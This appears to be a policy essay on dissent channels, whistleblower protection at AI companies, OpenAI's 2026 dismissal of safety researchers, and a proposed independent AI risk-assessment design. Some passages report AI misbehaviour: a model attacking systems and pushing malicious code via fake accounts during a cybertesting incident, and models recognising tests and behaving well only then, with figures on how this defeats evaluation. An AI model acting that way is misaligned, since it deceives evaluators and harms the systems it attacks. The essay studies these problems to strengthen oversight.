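Agencies' representatives argue over a draft estimate line by line. If one agency can't accept a judgement, it writes its own version, and the agency heads approve the text with the dissent included. The dissenting agency's head takes part in that approval, so the others can't easily punish the agency. But an analyst who disagrees with their own agency usually has to persuade its leaders first. A printed dissent may also go unread. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary of the Iraq estimate.

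The 2004 intelligence law also requires the director of national intelligence to name an ombudsman whom analysts can approach about politicization. The ombudsman can advise analysts, arbitrate, recommend changes and open inquiries, but can't rewrite an assessment. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported to the Senate on intelligence about interference in the 2020 election. Analysts working on Russia had complained that officials were delaying or distorting their reports. Zulauf also found that some analysts working on China had been reluctant to share their findings because they disliked the policies those findings might support. In both cases he found pressure to play down a threat, but his report came two months after the election.

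The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with a policy. Under its long-standing rules, the policy planning staff acknowledge a message within two working days, send it to the department's leaders and then write a substantive reply. The rules forbid retaliation, but the Nixon administration recalled Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, after he forwarded his staff's protest in April 1971 against their government's silence about mass killings in East Pakistan.

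The channel's best-known warning since then came on 13 July 2021, when 23 employees of the embassy in Kabul wrote that the city could fall soon after American troops left at the end of August. It fell on 15 August. The department says its leaders read the message and replied promptly, but so little time was left that the reply couldn't do much. When a House committee later demanded the message, the department resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters.

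The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has the most thorough process of the four. An employee normally tells a supervisor about a disagreement before filing a differing professional opinion. A panel of three colleagues reviews the opinion, and the dissenter can suggest candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager reads the panel's report and issues a written decision, which the dissenter can appeal.

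In 2013 Michael Peck, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, argued that the plant should not keep running until its owner showed that it could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults. A review panel rejected his argument, and he lost his appeal. He got a technical answer, but it came from the agency whose earlier judgement he was disputing. In 2018 an internal NRC study reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed managers had punished them for it.

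### The removals of 2025

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The FBI accepted the main judgement but thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate. The council printed the FBI's view, so the ordinary way of recording dissent worked.

In May, about a week after the assessment became public, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Officials told Fox News that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias against President Trump.

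In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, the agency had concluded in a preliminary assessment, which was leaked, that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump was saying at the time that the strikes had "obliterated" it. The Pentagon said Kruse was removed because it had lost confidence in him. The White House had called the assessment wrong, and the CIA's director said that other intelligence showed damage that would take years to repair.

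The evidence of retaliation is stronger for Collins than for Kruse. An aide to Gabbard had pressed Collins to reconsider the Venezuela finding, and Collins was removed soon after it was published. Kruse stayed for two months after the leak, and Hegseth removed two other senior officers on the same day as Kruse. Kruse's agency had also labelled its Iran assessment as low confidence, so officials could honestly disagree with it. But even without proof of the motive, an analyst who saw both removals could conclude that reporting unwelcome findings was risky.

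None of the four channels would have protected either leader. They exist for people who disagree with an official position, whereas Collins and Kruse lost their jobs after their own agencies' official assessments displeased the administration. The ombudsman could have opened an inquiry into Gabbard's office, but Gabbard was the ombudsman's boss.

### What the law protects at AI companies

| Law | Who is protected | Concerns covered | Protected recipients |
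|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| European Union law | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company and public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
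| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in Congress) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers, and some security lapses | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress and the company |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to accept anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about smaller harms would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of other laws.

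European law has tighter deadlines. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The law also protects people who go public when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. But a model can be dangerous even if its developer hasn't broken the AI Act. It is also unclear how much these rules would help an employee in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

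The American bill would cover dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

People who only disagree with a risk assessment get little protection from any of these laws. Suppose an employee thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, but the company puts it at 1% in its risk report. SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those a company makes reasonably and in good faith, so publishing a defensible estimate breaks no law. The employee would have to argue that the danger itself is specific and substantial, which is hard to show when the probability is disputed.

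Telling an outside evaluator is riskier. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that California protects disclosures to the government or inside a company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to AI safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

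### Reporting inside the company

In 2024, OpenAI's critics found that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. That June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to reach their company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and for protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed.

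OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan were not satisfied and wrote to Altman about the "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of how the company had behaved. Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff anonymously report breaches of its safety commitments to the responsible scaling officer.

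A hotline is useful only if employees believe they won't be fired for using it. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he sent the board a memo about weak security and got an official warning from human resources. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He says the company's stated reason was that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to the firing.

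### The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

Two years later, OpenAI had a similar dispute with three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak studied whether people could monitor a model by reading its written reasoning and was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

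| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | The Information publishes an article about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model is harder to monitor |
| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators employee-like access |
| 1 October | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has dismissed the three researchers |
| 7 October | An OpenAI research leader tells staff that the dismissals were not about raising concerns |
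| 8 October | The researchers publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies |
| 9 October | OpenAI publicly accuses them of a "significant breach of trust" |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces embedded assessments by METR and three other organisations |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the information about Astra and say they believe they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported the work.

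Each of them received a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He wrote, "Talking to METR was my job" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He called the dismissals "pretextual" (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

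Wang's case was about an executive's email, which she could read because OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end, but the IT department didn't remove it. She also says she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The memo of 7 October praised their contributions to safety. In its public statement, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company wrote that it does not "terminate any of our employees for raising concerns".

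OpenAI has not said publicly what information the safety researchers it fired allegedly mishandled. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the company didn't directly answer questions about which policies it says they broke or how it protects staff who raise concerns. Bot Mutiny also found no report of an outside review of either OpenAI's account or the researchers'.

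Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers after an internal investigation, that talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, that Balesni shared some material with outsiders, or that Wang opened a message that wasn't meant for her. OpenAI also agrees with the researchers' main recommendations, including embedding outside evaluators. The dispute is mostly about whether the company had authorised what the three did, and whether it would have dismissed someone less outspoken for the same thing.

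The circumstances are somewhat suspicious. All three had posted in September about safety or slowing AI development, and OpenAI dismissed them at about the same time, though they say the grounds differed. But their views alone don't explain the decision well, because 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow frontier development. Two of the three had worked on the same sensitive investigation, so an ordinary leak inquiry could also have led to several people at once.

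Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have followed their teams' norms while breaking a written rule that the company had seldom enforced. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissal was fair without seeing the rule and the evidence.

### What employees will tell an evaluator

The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Staff at OpenAI know that someone whose job included talking to METR lost that job, by his account because of how he talked to them. They don't know what he did wrong, and employees in that position will reasonably avoid conversations that are allowed as well as those that aren't.

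A small fall in each person's willingness to speak can matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five employees know about a flaw in a monitoring system and each independently has a 30% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that the evaluator hears about it is:

P(at least one tells) = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If fear reduces each person's chance of mentioning the flaw to 10%, the evaluator hears about it only 41% of the time. The rest of the time, the evaluator may truthfully report that interviews revealed no serious problems.

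Nobody has measured the size of the effect at OpenAI. The main evidence comes from the three researchers, who say their former colleagues are afraid to speak. They also have an interest in showing that the company was wrong to dismiss them. Fortune (2024) reported a similar complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, who described a "chilling effect" on employees trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI.

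The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That didn't happen, since METR was among the evaluators OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI's new interview rules at least tell employees which conversations the company has approved. But they help least with doubts about the company itself, which employees are least likely to want to discuss with its permission.

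### Resigning in protest

Employees who have no safe channel, or don't trust the one they have, can leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision and that his resignation drew lawmakers' attention. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, described a surge of public attention to AI risk.

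David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

Resigning is good evidence that someone is sincere, because it can mean giving up a well-paid job. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, since people can make that sacrifice over a mistaken belief. Resigning also removes one reason to doubt a warning. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, thought that people often dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype, according to Fortune (2024). A former employee with no shares in the company would be harder to dismiss in that way.

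On 8 October, the day the dismissed researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His advice makes most sense for employees whose objections managers ignore while their presence reassures the public. If many left together, the company would also find it harder to claim its safety work was adequate. Bengio has an interest here, since his nonprofit LawZero might hire some of the people who leave, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

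When dissenters leave, the company's later assessments become less reliable. Suppose eight members of a ten-person team put the chance of a serious accident at 5%, and the other two put it at 30%. The team's average is 10%. If those two resign, the average falls to 5%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. The company can then truthfully report that its experts have become less concerned. Without sincere dissenters, the remaining eight would probably also examine the evidence less thoroughly.

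Former employees also lose access to new evidence. Coxon could describe Anthropic as it was in September, but not the models it trained afterwards. The companies would keep building models after a wave of resignations, with fewer people inside looking for problems.

An employee can also disagree in public without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September that AI had a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. An employee who can say that and keep the job probably does more good by staying. The case for leaving is much stronger for someone whose managers have stopped listening, or who would have to sign a report they think is misleading.

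### False alarms and real secrets

Some dissenters are wrong, and public warnings can be hard to take back. The danger grows with the number of people who can act alone. Suppose a company has 300 safety employees, and each has a 1% chance per year of going public with a serious but mistaken alarm. If they act independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If every alarm first went to a reviewer who caught nine out of ten mistakes, the chance would fall to about 26%. This is a good reason to ask employees to use a confidential channel before they go to the press, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose the reviewer, because that reviewer might also reject true alarms that would delay a launch.

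AI companies also have secrets worth keeping. The dismissed researchers themselves thought the leak about Astra had done harm. Korbak and colleagues write that it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits on models that people can't monitor. A leak meant to make AI safer can therefore have the opposite effect.

But secrecy doesn't have to prevent someone from reporting a danger. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover a confidential conversation with METR about a risk that breaks no law, even if METR has already agreed to protect the company's secrets.

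A channel also has to protect people who turn out to be wrong. An engineer who notices something strange in a model's behaviour usually can't tell whether it is a real danger or a harmless fault. If false alarms end careers, engineers will wait until they are certain before reporting. SB 53 and European law both protect employees who had reasonable grounds for their belief, even if that belief was wrong.

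## How could an AI risk assessment body be built to resist both errors?

A body that assesses frontier AI could borrow many practices from intelligence agencies, including written dissents, rules about sources and separate teams. But AI assessors have some advantages and problems that intelligence analysts did not have.

### How far the comparison with intelligence goes

AI assessors can experiment on the thing they are assessing. AISI could replay its July incident with different instructions and count how often Mythos 5 attacked, whereas the CIA had to wait for Moscow to test another missile. Assessors can also watch a model after its release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of catastrophe. It was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident.

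Evidence about AI risk is harder to get than evidence about Soviet missiles was. The Soviet Union hid its missiles, but the United States could send a U-2 or recruit a spy. An outside AI evaluator usually has to get its evidence from the company it is judging, which has an interest in the result. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control.

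A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which no missile does. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real tasks. If it can't tell tests from real use, 500 independent tests have a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 39%:

P(caught at least once) = 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

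A model that recognised every test could pass any number of them and still behave unsafely elsewhere. In its review, METR cited evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a main reason to doubt Anthropic's tests. Anthropic conceded in its August report that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside AISI's own investigation. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The disagreement matters because an improvement that came from better training should last, while one that came from the models recognising the test might disappear in real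 use.

The event that AI assessors fear most may have no precedent. A nuclear war between the superpowers had no precedent either, but historians could eventually count their missiles. AI assessors need similar facts that can be checked, such as whether attackers get past a model's safeguards.

### Which lessons from Iraq apply to AI?

In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, Buck (2025), who admits to not being an expert on the war, suggests that an AI disaster could strengthen a group with a policy ready, even if the disaster had little to do with that policy. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave power to a faction that already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, although Iraq had no part in them. Buck thinks a terrible misuse of AI could similarly empower people who mostly worry about AI taking over.

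A shock can also help people who play risks down. A reader replying to Buck's essay thinks DeepSeek's success with relatively little computing power probably helped opponents of regulation, even though it arguably strengthened the case for export controls.

This lesson seems to apply to AI. Six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the think tank CNAS used it to call for government action in *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). By September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reported security experts' view that familiar security controls could largely contain such threats. But unlike the 2001 attacks, which revealed nothing about Iraq's weapons, the break-in was direct evidence of what AI models do, so it was reasonable to become more worried after it. Still, one break-in can't show how likely a catastrophe is. An assessment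 body could prepare by writing down in advance which kinds of incident would change its estimates, and by roughly how much.

Buck also thinks that people outside the Bush administration trusted it too much because a lot of its evidence was secret. This lesson also applies to AI companies, whose redactions can hide evidence of danger or of safety. Buck suggests, more tentatively, that the agencies overcorrected for having underestimated Iraq before 1991. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress could overcorrect too.

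Analysts' central error about Iraq was misjudging whether the weapons existed. That error is less relevant to AI because nobody doubts that the models exist. The dispute is over what the models can do, what they tend to do and whether safeguards would stop them.

### Auditing the companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes four levels of audit. The costs are loose estimates.

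| Level | Length | Access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | External interface and limited internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Some model internals, company records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment and problems in areas not sampled |
| 3 | Several years | All models, systems and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
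| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 audits for all frontier AI, and level 2 audits soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when it appeared in January 2026. Auditors at level 2 still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic matched a level 2 audit in its length and interviews, but METR didn't get to try the unreleased models.

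Under the proposal's independence rules, lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit. Their firms wouldn't sell it consulting services or depend on it for much of their income. Other industries often cap income from one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which may be too strict when there are so few frontier companies. People would have to wait before moving between auditor and company. From level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count this against it.

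These rules mostly address ties to the audited company, which tend to make findings too reassuring. An auditor whose donors expect alarming results could satisfy nearly all of the rules. Several co-authors also work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could be paid to do the audits.

### Evidence before verification

Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI safety, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify. She would rather have outsiders investigate the way scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

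She expects three benefits. Companies would learn which safety methods work elsewhere, since competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast AI development, could join the debate. And readers could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones.

Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff make full openness impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, evaluators currently have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

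Brundage and colleagues think that openness alone can't produce well-founded trust, because some details should stay confidential and others take an expert to interpret. The disagreement is partly about timing. Auditors can already check whether a company followed its own release procedure, but they can't verify that a model would never seek power, because nobody knows what evidence would show that. For that question, Cotra's kind of investigation has to come first.

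### A weekly risk council

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, wants the government to react faster. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she proposes an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of Chinese models. They would write a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against each. One White House official would decide how to respond and could order more tests.

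Easterly supports the idea with warnings that people ignored before the 2001 attacks, the *Challenger* space shuttle explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. All of these warnings came true, but a fair test would also include false alarms, such as the missile gap and Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction.

The council's main question would be "What is the most dangerous plausible story these signals could be telling us?" For Iraq in September 2002, the answer would probably have been Curveball's mobile germ factories. Like the question put to Team B, it leads assessors to look for error in only one direction. It would help if the council also asked for the most reassuring plausible story, and for a probability for each.

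The companies on Easterly's council would be discussing their own models, secrecy would keep outsiders from checking the result, and the official in charge would serve the president. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues for spreading power over AI security among civilian and intelligence agencies, Congress and outside groups. The council would still be useful in an emergency, when a rough answer this week is better than a careful one in three months.

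### One assessment from start to finish

The design below combines parts of these proposals with lessons from the earlier cases. No one has tried the whole design, and all the numbers are invented.

| Step | Failure it guards against | Main cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body sets the question and threshold | A company sets itself an easy test | Outsiders may misunderstand the system | Lobbying over who sits on the body |
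| Two teams assess the same data separately | One team's bias or blind spot | Twice the fees and demands on company staff | Showing both teams only the best records |
| A neutral editor publishes both views | Buried dissents and forced agreement | A longer and less tidy report | Favouring one team through order and wording |
| The editor logs every redaction | Selective evidence | Arguments that delay publication | Calling embarrassing facts trade secrets |
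| An outside scorer checks the forecasts | Careless alarm or reassurance | Years of record-keeping | Choosing questions with obvious answers |

**The question.** A company plans to release a model that is very good at hacking. A public body whose members the company didn't choose asks how likely it is that, within six months of release, attackers will use the model to do at least $100 million of damage. It decides that an estimate above 3% from either team will delay the release until the company improves its safeguards. It keeps the 3% secret until both teams have answered, so that neither can aim just below it. (This will work less well after a few releases, when people can guess the number.)

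The companies' own standards are weak, though copying them would be easier. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers. A company that adopted the best practices found among them would score 54%, three times the median. An outside body can also be too strict. If it set the threshold at 0.01%, almost every capable model would fail, and nobody could use the results to identify the dangerous ones.

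The body draws two teams by lot from a list of qualified evaluators and pays them from a common fund. The list includes security engineers who think the danger is overstated and researchers who fear a catastrophe. Both teams get the same data, but each can also run its own tests and choose which records to inspect, because an omission by the company would otherwise mislead both. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but had little chance of finding what it had left out.

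Seven weeks later, each team splits its estimate into three parts:

| | Attackers get past the safeguards | They then try a large attack | The attack succeeds | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Team 2 | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

The teams agree about the attackers' intentions and disagree most about the safeguards, which they can test. In an extra week of testing, they get past the safeguards more often than Team 1 expected but less often than Team 2 expected. Team 1 raises its first figure to 40%, for an overall risk of 2%, and Team 2 lowers its own to 50%, for a risk of 5%. One estimate is still above the threshold, so the company strengthens the safeguards. After three weeks of repairs and new tests, the teams put the risk at 0.5% and 2%, and the release can go ahead.

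If either team can delay a release, the body will stop more models, both dangerous and safe, so it has to settle that trade-off openly and in advance.

An editor who belongs to neither team writes the summary. The first page gives both estimates, explains the remaining disagreement about how often attacks would succeed, and includes any team member's dissent. The company can correct factual errors and have its objections printed in the report, but it can't change the conclusions.

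METR's review of the sabotage report offers a good format because it records doubts that a one-sentence verdict would leave out. For each of Anthropic's claims, METR rated the reasoning and the evidence and said whether it agreed. METR accepted the overall conclusion but marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

**The redactions.** The company asks to remove nine passages. For each one, the log gives the general subject, the reason and whether it affected a conclusion. An arbitrator settles disputes. METR used similar tests on the five redactions in the sabotage report and found them mostly appropriate, though one passage marked as intellectual property contained none. (It was commercially sensitive.)

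The log also has to cover what the company tells the teams privately. METR dropped or softened several objections after Anthropic sent it information that readers never saw. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was redacted, as METR found in its study of research speed. So each team also states what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone. If Team 2 estimates 2% but would have estimated 1% from the public evidence, readers learn that the private evidence raised its estimate of the risk, without learning what that evidence was.

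The company can't withdraw once the teams have started, because a company that can leave silently has the most reason to do so when the findings are bad. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR let companies leave silently until they approved the release of their information, and it noted redactions only when it thought them highly relevant. It also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected such decisions.

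The $100 million attack will probably never happen, so the body also scores the teams on forecasts of smaller events. Suppose it asks whether anyone will publish a working method of getting past the safeguards within 60 days. Team 1 says 30%, Team 2 says 60%, and someone does. Team 2 gets the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.49. One question shows very little, but after several dozen, a team that keeps overstating or understating such risks should start to stand out. The body writes the questions itself so the teams can't pick easy ones.

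A warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm. Team 2 estimated a 5% risk before the company strengthened its safeguards, so nobody can now check whether that estimate was right. The scorer should therefore count only forecasts about the model as the company released it. Otherwise teams would learn that useful warnings damage their record.

### Conflicts the design leaves

Because so many experts have ties to AI companies, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor without such ties. This compromise is reasonable because inside knowledge is most useful for finding weaknesses, while a conflict of interest probably does the most damage when someone writes the conclusion. But the choice of tests also affects the conclusion, so the other team should be able to repeat the tests.

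Staffing is a bigger obstacle than funding. Two level 2 audits for each of 20 releases a year would cost about $40 million at the lowest estimate. METR alone reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It would be much harder to find 40 qualified teams a year, or enough company staff to answer their questions.

Evidence too sensitive to publish is also risky to share privately, because thieves can steal it from the evaluator. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. Evaluators have secrets too, such as their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware that could protect both sides. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

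Confidentiality can also silence an evaluator who knows that a company's public statement is misleading. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes a rule that staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Where such a rule applies, the full report should go to the company's board and a regulator, and the editor should have the right to correct false public descriptions of the report.

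The assessment takes about three months, during which a company may change its model several times. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the system changes significantly. The body could require a short review of small changes and a new assessment only for large ones, though companies would then have a reason to call every change small. In an emergency, a council like Easterly's could issue a provisional judgement with an expiry date, and the two teams could check it later. If a company is slow to hand over records, the teams should publish on time with a wider range of estimates and explain why, so that the company gains nothing by stalling.

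Two teams can also make a settled question look open. The body reduces this danger by choosing teams by lot instead of for their views, and by not asking them to disagree. If both teams estimate 1%, the body should report that without seeking a critic for balance. A lone dissenter should get enough space to explain the evidence, but readers also need to know how many assessors looked at it and disagreed. The editor will still sometimes have to judge an objection too weak for the first page. That decision should be public, with the full objection in an appendix, because the State Department's dissent on Iraq would have looked weak to most of the other agencies.
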